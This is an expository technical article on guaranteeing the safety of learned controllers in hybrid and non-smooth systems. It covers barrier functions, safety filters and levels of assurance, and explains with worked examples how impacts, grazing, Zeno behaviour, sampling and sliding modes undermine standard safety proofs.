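# Guaranteeing the safety of learned controllers in hybrid and non-smooth systems

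## Hybrid systems, learned controllers and what a safety guarantee is

A hybrid system is one whose state changes both continuously and through discrete events. In a walking robot, for example, the body swings smoothly over the standing leg until the other foot strikes the ground, when its velocity changes instantly. Cars with gearboxes, switching power converters and robot hands that grasp and release objects are also hybrid systems. Engineers increasingly run such machines with learned controllers. A learned controller, or policy, is a rule that maps states to control inputs. It is usually a neural network, and it is produced by training rather than from a designer's equations. It is difficult to guarantee that a machine under such a controller stays within its limits, so that the robot does not fall and the converter does not exceed its rated current.

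### The parts of a hybrid system

Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, model a simple two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. The stance leg stands on the ground and carries the body like an upside-down pendulum, while the swing leg keeps a fixed length and a fixed angle to it. Let $m$ be the mass of the body, $r$ the length of the stance leg, $\theta$ its angle from the vertical, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $u$ the force that the robot applies along the leg. During a step the walker obeys

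$$\ddot r = r\dot\theta^2 + \frac{u}{m} - g\cos\theta, \qquad \ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - 2\dot r\dot\theta}{r}.$$

The state is $(r, \theta, \dot r, \dot\theta)$, and its smooth motion under these equations is the flow. The flow ends when the state reaches the guard, the set of states at which a discrete event can or must happen. Here the guard contains the states in which the swing foot is at ground height and moving down. The direction matters because a foot that has just lifted off is also at ground height. At the guard, a reset map gives the state just after the event from the state just before it. For this walker, it removes all momentum along the swing leg, adds a push from the old stance leg and swaps the roles of the two legs.

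A mode is a discrete regime of a hybrid system with its own equations of motion. The simple walker has only one mode, since the same equations apply again after the legs swap. A robot with real feet has more modes. *Robust Push Recovery on Bipedal Robots* (2025) splits heel-to-toe walking into fully actuated, under-actuated and over-actuated modes, and represents them as a directed graph in which events such as heel strike and toe-off trigger the transitions.

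All of this fits one standard form, which Sanfelice and Altın (2026), in *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, write for a state $x$ and an input $u$:

$$\dot x = F(x,u)\ \text{ when } (x,u)\in C, \qquad x^+ = G(x,u)\ \text{ when } (x,u)\in D.$$

The state $x$ follows the differential equation while it is in the flow set $C$, and it jumps to the new value $x^+$ when it is in the jump set $D$. If the two sets overlap, the system may either flow or jump in the overlap. The jump set is the guard, and $G$ is the reset map. For a system with several modes, $x$ can include an integer that represents the mode, which stays constant during flow and changes at jumps.

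The bouncing ball is the textbook case. With height $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, it reads

$$\dot x_1 = x_2,\quad \dot x_2 = -g \quad\text{when } x_1 \ge 0; \qquad x_1^+ = 0,\quad x_2^+ = -\lambda x_2 + u \quad\text{when } x_1 = 0,\ x_2 \le 0.$$

The coefficient of restitution $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps after an impact, and $u \ge 0$ is an optional kick from the floor. Without the kick, the energy $g x_1 + x_2^2/2$ stays constant in flight and is multiplied by $\lambda^2$ at each bounce. A ball that falls from one metre with $\lambda = 0.8$ therefore rises to 64 centimetres, then to 41. The flight times also shrink, and their sum is finite, so the model completes infinitely many bounces in about 4.1 seconds. Engineers call this Zeno behaviour, and many theorems, including the one that Madabushi and colleagues prove for their walker, assume that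 it does not occur. It is also a good reason to index trajectories by a pair $(t, j)$, where $t$ is the elapsed time and $j$ is the number of jumps so far, as Sanfelice and Altın do.

The second example in their paper matters for any learned controller, even on a smooth machine. A computer reads the state, computes an input, and holds that input until the next tick of its clock. In the standard form, the held input and a timer become part of the state. During flow, the held input stays constant and the timer runs. When the timer reaches the sampling period, a jump replaces the held input with a new one and resets the timer to zero. This makes a drone in free flight a hybrid system when a neural network updates its input fifty times a second, although the drone's own dynamics are smooth.

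### Switching, impact and friction

A function or system is non-smooth when it has kinks or jumps, so its derivatives do not exist at some states. Hybrid systems are non-smooth in different ways, and a method that handles one kind of non-smoothness may fail on another.

In a switched system, the equations change at events, but the continuous state does not jump. When a car changes gear, its acceleration jumps but its speed does not, so the trajectory has a kink but no gap. The same holds for the currents and voltages in a converter when a transistor opens. Some switches happen when the state reaches a guard in the state space, some when the controller commands them, and some at times unknown in advance.

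Impacts are more severe because the state itself jumps. In rigid-body models, an impact changes the velocities but not the positions. *Stable Walking for Bipedal Locomotion under Foot-Slip via Virtual Nonholonomic Constraints* (2026) uses a reset map of this form when a foot touches down. The paper also lets the standing foot slide, so its model includes both impacts and friction.

Contact and dry friction need a further idea. Two bodies exert no normal force on each other while there is a gap between them, and once they press together there is no gap. The gap $d$ and the normal force $f_n$ are thus both non-negative and never both positive. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, use the usual shorthand for such a complementarity condition:

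$$0 \le d \perp f_n \ge 0,$$

where the symbol $\perp$ means that the product of the two quantities is zero. Friction follows the same either-or pattern. Coulomb's law limits the sideways force to $\mu f_n$, with $\mu$ the friction coefficient. A contact that sticks can have any friction force up to that limit; a contact that slides has exactly the limiting force, directed against the motion. Take a block that presses on the floor with 10 newtons, with $\mu = 0.5$. Push it sideways with 3 newtons, and friction answers with 3 and the block stays. Push with 8, and friction supplies only 5 and the block slides.

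Nobody has to list the modes of such a system beforehand, because they emerge from solving the conditions, as Beker and colleagues stress. The system still has modes, though. Each contact is open, sticking or sliding, so four contact points allow up to 81 combinations. Most robotics simulators advance in fixed time steps and solve for the contact forces over each whole step, rather than searching for the exact instant of each contact event. This takes less computation but loses some accuracy. Several simulators also relax the conditions to make them easier to solve, and the tutorial shows that this can produce artefacts such as bodies that lift off or creep when they should not. A policy trained in a simulator has therefore learned from that simulator's approximation of contact, which differs somewhat from physical contact.

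### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a policy for such machines. At each time step the policy reads the state $x_t$ and issues an input $u_t$; the machine, or more often a simulation of it, moves to the next state, and a reward function $R$ that the designer wrote returns a number, for instance high for forward speed and low for a fall. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of rewards,

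$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. In the common actor-critic arrangement, which Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe, one network (the actor) is the policy and a second (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow from a given state or action. The training procedure runs the actor, corrects the critic's estimates from what happened, and shifts the actor's weights towards inputs that the critic rates higher. It repeats this over a great many runs.

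Model-free versions of the procedure need no equations of motion, only the ability to run the system. This lets them work on machines with complicated contact, but it also makes safety hard to guarantee. The objective is an average, so a rare fall barely lowers it if the other runs score well. The result is also often a black-box system, which people can simulate or run but whose equations are not available to the method that should check it. Even when equations exist, they may be too complicated to use. *MARCH* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk over sparse footholds, first writes down the general hybrid model of walking. Because that model is hard to plan with, it then turns to simpler ones, including a linear inverted pendulum with a reset at every step. A safety proof for the pendulum would not by itself show that the humanoid is safe.

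### Constraint set, safe set and forward invariance

The constraint set contains the states that the specification allows, such as those in which the robot is upright or the vehicle is not touching a wall. A system in this set may still be unable to stay there. For example, Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot may have clearance from an obstacle but be unable to avoid a collision because of its speed, its orientation or the obstacle's motion. The safe set contains only the states from which some control can keep the system in the constraint set from then on.

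A vehicle driving straight at a wall shows the difference between the constraint set and the safe set. Let $d$ be its distance from the wall and $v$ its speed towards it, and suppose it can brake at up to 1 m/s². The constraint set is $d \ge 0$. The vehicle needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from speed $v$, so while it is moving towards the wall, the safe set is $d \ge v^2/2$. At 2 m/s and 1.5 metres from the wall, it satisfies the constraint but can no longer avoid the crash, because it needs 2 metres to stop.

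A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. This depends on the controller, so the same set can be invariant under a policy that brakes carefully but not under one that brakes late. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) notes that, in general, no controller can make the whole constraint set forward invariant, so one looks for a subset in which the system can start and stay. A safety proof of this kind must show that the chosen set lies inside the constraint set and that the controller keeps the system in the chosen set. Many papers call the constraint set the "safe set". Lindemann, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*, call it the "geometric safe set", which distinguishes it from the smaller set they certify.

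### The barrier condition and the safety filter

Nobody can check forward invariance by following every trajectory, since there are infinitely many. A control barrier function replaces that task with a condition on single states. Take a smooth system whose input enters linearly, $\dot x = f(x) + B(x)u$, with $u$ limited to a set $U$ of available inputs, and a differentiable function $h$ that is non-negative exactly on a set $S$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if

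$$\sup_{u\in U}\ \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + B(x)u\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The expression on the left is the fastest rate at which any available input can make $h$ grow. Deep inside $S$, where $h$ is large, the condition lets $h$ fall quickly. Near the edge it lets $h$ fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all.

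This suffices by a comparison argument. If the controller always picks an input that satisfies the inequality, then $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ along the trajectory. The solution $y$ of $\dot y = -\alpha(y)$ that starts at the same value as $h$ decreases towards zero without crossing it. Since $h$ never drops below $y$, the trajectory stays in $S$. If $\alpha(h) = \alpha h$ for a constant $\alpha$, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$. Lindemann and colleagues, who give the argument in this form, require a continuous controller and impose the condition on an open region around $S$ so that it also holds just outside the boundary.

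The condition becomes a safety filter, a component that passes the learned controller's input when it is safe and alters it when it is not. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes the filter in its standard form:

$$u^*(x) = \arg\min_{u\in U}\ \|u - u_{\text{nom}}(x)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+B(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

Here $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the input the policy proposes, and the filter applies the closest input that satisfies the barrier condition. The objective is quadratic and the condition is linear in $u$, so if $U$ is also defined by linear constraints, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step.

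For the vehicle, the distance $d$ alone cannot serve as a barrier function. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the input, so no input can satisfy the condition close to the wall. The function $h = d - v^2/2$ works on the safe set. With $u$ as the acceleration towards the wall, the condition becomes $u \le \alpha h/v - 1$ for positive $v$. Suppose the vehicle is 2.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, so that $h = 0.5$, and the policy proposes to hold its speed. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter replaces the proposed input and brakes at 0.75 m/s². With $\alpha = 4$, it leaves the input unchanged and brakes harder later. At 8 metres and the same speed, it does not intervene with either setting. Both settings keep the vehicle from hitting the wall in this model, but the filter intervenes later when $\alpha$ is larger.

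Finding $h$ is the hard part for systems more complicated than this example, but the same form still applies. Derajić writes the safety function as a directly computed distance minus a non-negative correction for the dynamics (the $v^2/2$ above) and trains a network to supply only the correction. Because the correction is never negative, the predicted safe set never overlaps a known obstacle, whatever errors the network makes. The set may still include states in which the system is moving too fast to stop.

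Filters have known weaknesses even on smooth systems. The program may have no solution when the barrier condition and the actuator limits conflict. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) observes that a controller that would bring the system to rest at its target may no longer do so once a filter changes its inputs. The filtered input must also vary regularly enough with the state for the equations of motion to have a well-defined solution, and *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which it does. The same paper notes that barrier functions have long been used to verify hybrid systems. However, the smooth condition above limits only the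 rate of change of $h$, so it does not limit how $h$ changes across a reset.

### Four strengths of assurance

"Safe" means different things in different papers. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) distinguishes three levels, in which a method encourages the system to respect a constraint, ensures that it does with some probability, or guarantees it. For learned controllers on hybrid machines, it also helps to consider what the assurance is based on, which gives four strengths: a limit on expected cost, a statistical bound from tests, a proof that holds if a model is right, and a proof that needs only stated bounds on an unknown system.

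Reinforcement learning can limit an expected cost while maximising reward. The designer defines the cost, say 1 for every time step outside the constraint set, and training must keep its expected sum within a limit. If the limit is 1 per run, without discounting, a policy meets it exactly when it keeps a robot upright in 99 of every 100 runs and leaves it on the ground for 100 steps in the other. Kushwaha and Biron warn that such limits are weaker than safety at every time step and do not by themselves make any set forward invariant. They are attractive because they need no model. The 2022 survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* found that most research on safe reinforcement learning treated safety as a soft constraint, as part of what training optimises.

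A statistical bound comes from running the finished system many times and counting failures. Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, draw $N$ random starting states from a candidate set, simulate one step of a walker from each, and count the $k$ runs that end outside the set. The bound $\epsilon$ on the true failure probability is the largest $e$ for which $k$ or fewer failures would still have probability at least $\beta$:

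$$\epsilon = \max\Big\{e : \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}e^j(1-e)^{N-j} \ge \beta\Big\}.$$

With no failures, the bound reduces to $1 - \beta^{1/N}$. For 2,000 runs without a failure and $\beta = 10^{-9}$, it is 1.03%, and the chance that unlucky sampling has made it false is at most one in a billion. At the more usual 95% confidence, the bound from the same runs is 0.15%. The method works on a black-box system, but the runs must be independent and come from the distribution that the claim is about. The tester must also fix the set before the final test. Dietrich and colleagues use earlier samples to shape their set, so they draw fresh ones for the certificate.

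Probabilistic safety requirements also differ in what the probability refers to. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the requirement that the whole trajectory stay in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. Brunke and colleagues state their requirement for each time step, which is much weaker over a long run. If every step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 steps stays safe only about 37% of the time.

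If the model is right, a proof covers every state in a set, not just a sample. Madabushi and colleagues surround the walker's regular gait with a tube of ellipsoids that provably contains all nearby trajectories. They find every place where the tube meets the guard and apply the reset map to those slices. If the results all lie inside the ellipsoid where the step began, the tube is forward invariant. The theorem assumes exact integration of the tube, but the program uses small Euler steps, so the proof doesn't account for some numerical error. Dietrich and colleagues compared proof and sampling on the compass-gait walker, a standard two-legged model. Their sampled set was ten times larger than the proved one, but 1.58% of 13,000 test points left it after a step, while none left the proved set.

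Both of those results concern a simulated walker, and a wrong model makes a proof unreliable for the real machine, just as it does a simulation. Suppose a vehicle's brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of the assumed 1 m/s². A vehicle that starts at the edge of its "safe" set, 2 metres from a wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, then hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s, even though the proof is correct for the assumed braking. Tests on the physical machine would have revealed the problem, so the order of the four strengths does not rank how much to trust a given result.

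The remaining strength of guarantee addresses this problem by proving safety for a whole family of systems at once. Brunke and colleagues write the true dynamics as a known part plus an unknown part, and robust control requires only that the unknown part lie in a stated, bounded set. One common scheme plans with the known part under tightened constraints, while a second controller keeps the true state in a tube around the plan for any unknown part within the bound. For the vehicle, a designer who knows only that the brakes deliver at least 0.8 m/s² can use $h = d - v^2/1.6$, which requires 2.5 metres at 2 m/s instead of the nominal model's 2 metres. The resulting controller is more cautious than most vehicles in the family need. The classical versions also mostly require the known part to be linear, and a machine with impacts is not linear. The bound is still an assumption, and if a wet floor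 allows only 0.5 m/s² of braking, the vehicle can meet this distance requirement and still hit the wall.

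## Why jumps and mode switches break the usual safety arguments

The barrier argument for smooth systems assumes that the equations of motion have a solution that lasts for the whole period the guarantee covers. The solution must move continuously, so that it cannot leave a set without crossing the edge, and the barrier condition must hold at every instant. Many other proofs also assume that trajectories starting close together stay fairly close, because nobody can check every starting point separately. Hybrid systems can violate each of these assumptions, and fixing one violation usually doesn't fix the others.

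### A reset can throw a safe state out of the constraint set

Suppose a mass slides towards a moving paddle. It can brake at up to 2 m/s², and its speed $v$ must never exceed 4 m/s. When it hits the paddle, it leaves at 0.8 times its impact speed plus 1.5 m/s. The function $h = 4 - v$ passes the smooth test everywhere, since braking always makes $h$ grow, but that test considers only the flow. A safety filter built on $h$ lets the mass coast at 3.9 m/s, because coasting leaves $h$ unchanged. The mass then hits the paddle and leaves at 4.62 m/s, above the limit.

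The comparison argument depends on $h$ passing through zero before it becomes negative. Here $h$ jumps from 0.1 to −0.62 without passing through zero.

The correct safe set comes from working backwards from the paddle. The speed after impact stays within the limit only if $0.8v + 1.5 \le 4$, so the impact speed must be at most 3.125 m/s. Full braking over a distance $d$ lowers $v^2$ by $4d$. While the mass approaches the paddle, its speed must therefore satisfy

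$$v^2 \le 3.125^2 + 4d \approx 9.77 + 4d.$$

When the mass is 1 metre from the paddle and moving at 3.9 m/s, it is within the 4 m/s speed limit but can no longer avoid exceeding it. Even with full braking, it hits the paddle at 3.35 m/s and leaves at 4.18 m/s. The highest safe speed at that distance is 3.71 m/s. The impact adds no restriction only when the mass is more than 1.56 metres away, because full braking from 4 m/s then slows it enough before it hits the paddle.

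Chai and Sanfelice (2018), in *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part I)*, give conditions for the general case. For the flow they build on Nagumo's theorem, which requires that at every boundary point of a set $K$ the velocity point into the set or along its edge. For the jumps they require that every jump from a state in $K$ land in $K$:

$$G(K \cap D) \subset K.$$

Both conditions must hold wherever the system may either flow or jump. They must also hold for every disturbance the model allows. If the paddle's push varies between 1.3 and 1.7 m/s, the highest safe impact speed drops from 3.125 to 2.875 m/s. The proof is also sensitive to errors in the reset map. If the paddle returns 0.85 of the impact speed instead of 0.8, a mass that arrives at the supposedly safe 3.125 m/s leaves at 4.16 m/s.

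The controller of the sliding mass has no influence at the moment of impact, so safety depends entirely on what it did before. Some machines also have an input at the jump. Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems*, study a pendulum that strikes a wall, where the controller sets a force during the swing and the coefficient of restitution at the impact. Their safety filter can alter both, and they know of no earlier filter of this kind for hybrid systems. In a switched system, the safe sets of two modes may differ, so a state that is safe in the old mode may be unsafe in the new one.

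### Grazing and the growth of small errors

On a smooth system whose velocity changes with the state at a rate of at most $L$, two trajectories $x$ and $y$ satisfy

$$\|x(t) - y(t)\| \le e^{Lt}\,\|x(0) - y(0)\|.$$

With this bound, simulations from a finite grid of starting states also cover the states between them. *Hybrid Automata* (Johansson, Lygeros and colleagues, 2000) shows that the bound can fail for a hybrid system even if it holds within every mode. In one of the paper's examples, the reset map is discontinuous, and two trajectories that start $\epsilon$ apart are 1 apart after the jump, however small $\epsilon$ is.

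They also prove that continuity holds under extra conditions, including that trajectories cross mode boundaries at an angle and that the reset maps are continuous. Even then, two trajectories that start close together stay close only if compared at slightly different times. For example, if one ball is dropped from 1 metre and another from 1.001 metres, they hit the floor about 0.23 milliseconds apart. Between the two impacts, one ball is moving up at 3.5 m/s (with restitution 0.8) while the other is still falling at 4.4 m/s. Bringing the starting heights closer together shortens this interval, but the velocity difference of nearly 8 m/s remains. A safety condition that compares velocities at equal times will therefore fail briefly at every impact, even when nothing is wrong.

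Grazing is a worse problem. A trajectory grazes a guard when it touches it tangentially, so a tiny change of state decides whether the event happens at all. For example, a ball thrown upwards at 4.429 m/s just reaches a ceiling 1 metre above the hand. If it starts 1 mm/s faster, it hits the ceiling at 94 mm/s, and with restitution 0.8 the impact changes its velocity by about 170 mm/s, which is 170 times the original difference. With a starting difference of only 0.01 mm/s the factor is about 1,700, and it keeps growing as the difference shrinks, so no finite constant can replace $e^{Lt}$ as a bound.

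The ball's path still varies continuously with its initial state, because the weakest impacts change its velocity least. Continuity fails if an event has the same effect however slight the contact. For example, a robot's swing foot may just clear the edge of a step or just brush it. If a touch sensor in the foot switches the controller to another mode, even the slightest contact leads to a different motion.

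The usual tool for following small errors through an event is the saltation matrix. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, derive it and survey its uses. Let $F^-$ be the velocity of the state just before the event and $F^+$ just after it, $R$ the reset map, and $g$ a function that reaches zero at the guard. If neither $R$ nor $g$ depends explicitly on time, a small error $\delta x^-$ before the event becomes

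$$\delta x^+ = \Xi\,\delta x^-, \qquad \Xi = DR + \frac{(F^+ - DR\,F^-)\,Dg}{Dg\,F^-},$$

where $D$ denotes the derivative with respect to the state. The term $DR$ covers the fact that the reset acts on a slightly different state. The fraction covers timing. A displaced trajectory reaches the guard later or earlier by $\delta t = -Dg\,\delta x^-/(Dg\,F^-)$, and during that interval one trajectory still follows the old dynamics while the other already follows the new.

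For a ball that hits the floor at speed $s$ under gravity $\gamma$, with restitution $\lambda$, the formula gives

$$\Xi = \begin{pmatrix} -\lambda & 0 \\ (1+\lambda)\gamma/s & -\lambda \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row shows that an impact reverses the sign of a height error and multiplies its size by $\lambda$. The sign reverses because the ball that was higher lands later, and by then the other has already risen. The derivative of the reset alone would give no height error after the impact, because the reset sets the height to zero. The lower left entry is the velocity error per metre of height error. With $\lambda = 0.8$, it is 4 per second for an impact at 4.43 m/s and 177 per second for an impact at 0.1 m/s.

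Engineers multiply these matrices with the corresponding ones for the flow to check whether small errors die out over a full gait. *Duty Factor Predicts Robust Constrained Quadrupedal Locomotion Across Gait Types* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot and takes the largest singular value of the product, which is the most a small error can grow over the trajectory. Kong and colleagues point out that the saltation matrix is the identity when a foot lifts off without an abrupt change of force, so such an event doesn't affect the product.

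The saltation matrix is undefined at a grazing contact, because $Dg\,F^-$ is then zero. *The dynamics of a driven harmonic oscillator coupled to independent Ising spins* (2020) finds the same singularity in a physics model and explains that corrections are needed because some neighbouring trajectories cross the boundary while others miss it. Near grazing, a square-root term dominates the linear one, and *Singularity in the discrete-time model of impacting mechanical systems* (2015) shows how this term makes the derivative infinite. A single saltation matrix also fails when two guards meet, such as when two feet land together. Kong and colleagues recommend using the Bouligand derivative there, which combines the saltation matrices for the different orders in which the events can occur.

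Simultaneous contacts are common in legged robots. Banjanin and Burden (2017), in *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems*, simulate a two-legged robot whose legs push with different forces depending on which feet touch the ground. The robot's final body angle is a continuous but kinked function of its initial angle when it lands, and a discontinuous function when it lifts off. These kinks and discontinuities also disturb the gradients used in training. They matter even if the constraint surfaces cross at an angle, in which case they occupy a set of measure zero, because $n$ nearly simultaneous contacts in each of $k$ periods can divide the state space into as many as $(n!)^k$ smooth pieces. Four feet and three strides can produce up to 13,824 pieces, and a robot that trots or bounds stays near the boundaries between them.

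Even where the saltation matrix exists, it describes how errors behave only in the limit where they are very small. It can show that a gait is locally stable, but a safety proof for errors of, say, 2 centimetres also needs a bound on the terms the matrix leaves out.

### Zeno behaviour

The bouncing ball shows Zeno behaviour, infinitely many events in finite time. If it starts upwards from the floor at 10 m/s with restitution 0.9, its first flight lasts 2.04 seconds, and all its flights together last

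$$\frac{2 \cdot 10}{9.81\,(1-0.9)} \approx 20.4 \text{ seconds}.$$

After 100 bounces, the ball is about half a millisecond from the end of this period and still has infinitely many bounces to go. A real ball comes to rest. The model has no further bounce to continue from, so it does not determine what happens at 21 seconds unless its designer adds a rule for rest.

This undermines proofs by induction over events. Such a proof shows that the system starts safe, stays safe between events, and is still safe after each event, so it is safe after any number of events. For a smooth system with a regular clock, that covers all time, but for the bouncing ball it covers only the first 20.4 seconds. The standard definitions allow this. Chai and Sanfelice, for example, count a trajectory as complete if either its elapsed time or its number of jumps is unbounded, so a set can be forward invariant even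 if every trajectory in it lasts only a finite time.

Johansson and colleagues describe a model that hides a real failure. Two water tanks leak, and a controller directs a single inflow to whichever tank has fallen to its minimum level. Suppose that each tank loses 2 litres per second, the inflow is 3 litres per second, and each tank starts 5 litres above its minimum. Together they lose 1 litre per second, so after 10 seconds both are at the minimum. In the model, the controller switches faster and faster, completing infinitely many switches within those 10 seconds, and neither level falls below its minimum. An induction over switches would therefore certify the controller as safe. In reality the inflow is too small, and at least one tank drains. The model hides this because it treats switching as instantaneous.

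Simulators that locate the exact time of each event get stuck at such points. In *Zero-Crossing Location and Detection Algorithms For Hybrid System Simulation*, Zhang, Yeddanapudi and Mosterman (2008) simulated two bouncing balls whose floors drop at different times, like balls on a staircase. With the conventional method, the simulation effectively halted at 14.14 seconds, when the first ball came close to its Zeno point. Their method stops computing exact event times when too many events occur in a row or the relevant quantities stay within a tolerance. In *Enclosing the Behavior of a Hybrid System*, Konečný, Taha and colleagues tested a single ball in what are now old versions of several simulators. Some became slower and slower, and in others the ball fell through the floor.

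They also found that most verification tools of the time avoided the problem, either by assuming that the system had no Zeno behaviour or by requiring a limit on the number of events. Their method can continue past the Zeno point. It computes a box that contains all possible states during a time interval, applies the event to the box, and follows the flow from the result to the end of the interval. If every state this produces was already in the box, the event adds no new states, whether it happens once or infinitely often. The method loses precision because the box may be much larger than the set of states that the system can reach.

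Optimising a controller does not guarantee that it will avoid Zeno trajectories, in which infinitely many jumps occur in a finite time. *Optimality of Zeno Executions in Hybrid Systems* (2022) notes that such trajectories are expected with inelastic impacts, and studies a bouncing ball that a controller can push, with each push penalised. If the time horizon is long enough, the optimal strategy is to leave the ball alone through all its bounces and push only near the end. The standard optimality conditions for hybrid systems break down for such trajectories.

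### Events between two decisions

A controller that holds its input constant between sampling times cannot enforce the barrier condition at every instant. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that discrete-time designs explicitly guarantee safety only at the sampling times, so the system may violate its constraints between them.

An impact makes this worse, as the sliding mass shows. Let $h = 9.77 + 4d - v^2$, which describes the correct safe set, and let the controller make a decision every 0.1 seconds. At one decision, the mass is 0.3 metres from the paddle and moving at 3.2 m/s. This state is safe, since full braking need not begin until the mass is 0.12 metres away. A filter with $\alpha = 20$ per second lets the mass coast. It covers the 0.3 metres in 94 milliseconds, hits the paddle before the next decision and leaves at 4.06 m/s. A filter that ran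 continuously would have prevented this. To allow for one more period of coasting, the sampled filter must let the mass coast at this speed only when it is at least 0.44 metres from the paddle.

*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves a safety guarantee using such a margin. It limits how much $h$ can change from one tick to the next and adds a buffer $\delta$ for changes between ticks. If $\delta$ is large enough and the controller finds an input that meets this condition at every tick, the system is safe at all times. In smooth motion, a faster clock allows a smaller buffer because $h$ can fall less far in a shorter period. But when an event makes $h$ jump, the drop is the same size however fast the clock runs, so the designer has to choose $h$ so that the drop cannot occur.

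Tests of the controller can also miss events. A simulator typically detects an event by checking whether $g$ has changed sign between the start and end of a step. If a foot dips to the ground and lifts again within one step, $g$ changes sign twice and the simulator misses the contact. Zhang and colleagues describe a confusing variant with two subsystems. The simulator misses such an event when it runs one subsystem alone but detects it when it runs both, because an event in the other subsystem makes it examine the interior of the step. The combined simulation then disagrees with the separate ones, although no equation has changed. Missed events also weaken a statistical bound from test runs, because the failure count includes only the failures that the test software detected.

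### Chattering and Filippov solutions

A controller that chooses among a few fixed actions, such as opening or closing a transistor, makes the velocity of the state jump wherever its choice changes. If the motion on both sides of this switching surface points towards the surface, a trajectory that arrives there cannot continue in either mode, because each mode immediately sends it back into the other. The controller then switches infinitely fast, which engineers call chattering, and a slower motion along the surface may result. Zhang and colleagues report that simulators stall here much as they do at a Zeno point. The smooth safety argument fails even earlier, because it assumes that the differential equation has a solution, and no solution in the ordinary sense exists at the surface.

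Filippov's definition supplies one. At a point where the velocity is discontinuous, it allows every weighted average of the velocities that occur arbitrarily close by, ignoring any set of points that has measure zero. A solution is then a continuous path (absolutely continuous, to be exact) whose velocity is one of the allowed values at almost every time. If the velocities on the two sides of a surface $s(x) = 0$ are $f_1$ and $f_2$, and both point towards it, the state slides along the surface with

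$$f_s = w f_1 + (1-w) f_2, \qquad w = \frac{\nabla s^\top f_2}{\nabla s^\top (f_2 - f_1)}.$$

This weight $w$ makes the motion across the surface cancel.

The definition gives sensible results for dry friction. For the earlier block, with a friction limit of 5 newtons and a forward push of 3 newtons, the net force is −2 newtons when it slides forwards and 8 newtons when it slides backwards. Both forces drive its velocity towards zero. The weights that balance them are 0.8 and 0.2, so the average friction force is $0.8\cdot(-5) + 0.2\cdot 5 = -3$ newtons. This is the force that holds the block still under Coulomb's law.

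Sliding can also defeat a barrier function that meets its condition everywhere off the switching surface. Suppose a vehicle is in a channel that narrows to a point. Let $y$ be the remaining distance to the point and $x$ the sideways distance from the centre line, with walls at $|x| = y/2$. The vehicle moves forwards at 1 m/s and steers towards the centre line at 1 m/s from either side. The barrier function $h = y - 2|x|$ is positive between the walls. Off the centre line, the forward motion lowers $h$ by 1 per second and the steering raises it by 2, so $h$ grows. A vehicle that starts at $x = 0.5$ and $y = 2.5$ reaches the centre line after half a second with $h = 2$. It then slides along the line while $h$ falls by 1 per second, reaching zero two seconds later at the end of the channel.

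Checking the barrier condition at random points would have found no violation, because the centre line has zero area, even though the trajectory spends most of its time there. The violation arises because $h$ has a kink on that line. If $h$ were smooth there, its rate of change along an average of two velocities would be the average of the two rates, so two acceptable modes could not produce an unacceptable slide. Kinks are common in learned barrier functions because many neural networks consist of piecewise linear units. Jirwankar and colleagues handle kinks with a generalised derivative, which takes the worst rate of change over nearby points and so reveals the violation on the centre line.

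A physical controller switches at a finite rate, so the vehicle would weave around the line instead of following it exactly. With decisions every 20 milliseconds, it would stray by up to 2 centimetres but still reach the end of the channel. *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021) prevents infinitely fast switching by using different thresholds for the two directions. If both velocities instead point away from the surface, a state on the surface can leave on either side at any time. Filippov's definition then gives many solutions, and a safety proof must cover them all.

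### No algorithm decides safety for every hybrid system

No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach an unsafe state. The classical results concern hybrid automata, which describe a hybrid system as a finite graph of modes with real-valued variables, flows, guards and resets. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) identified much of the boundary between the classes for which an algorithm can decide reachability and those for which none can.

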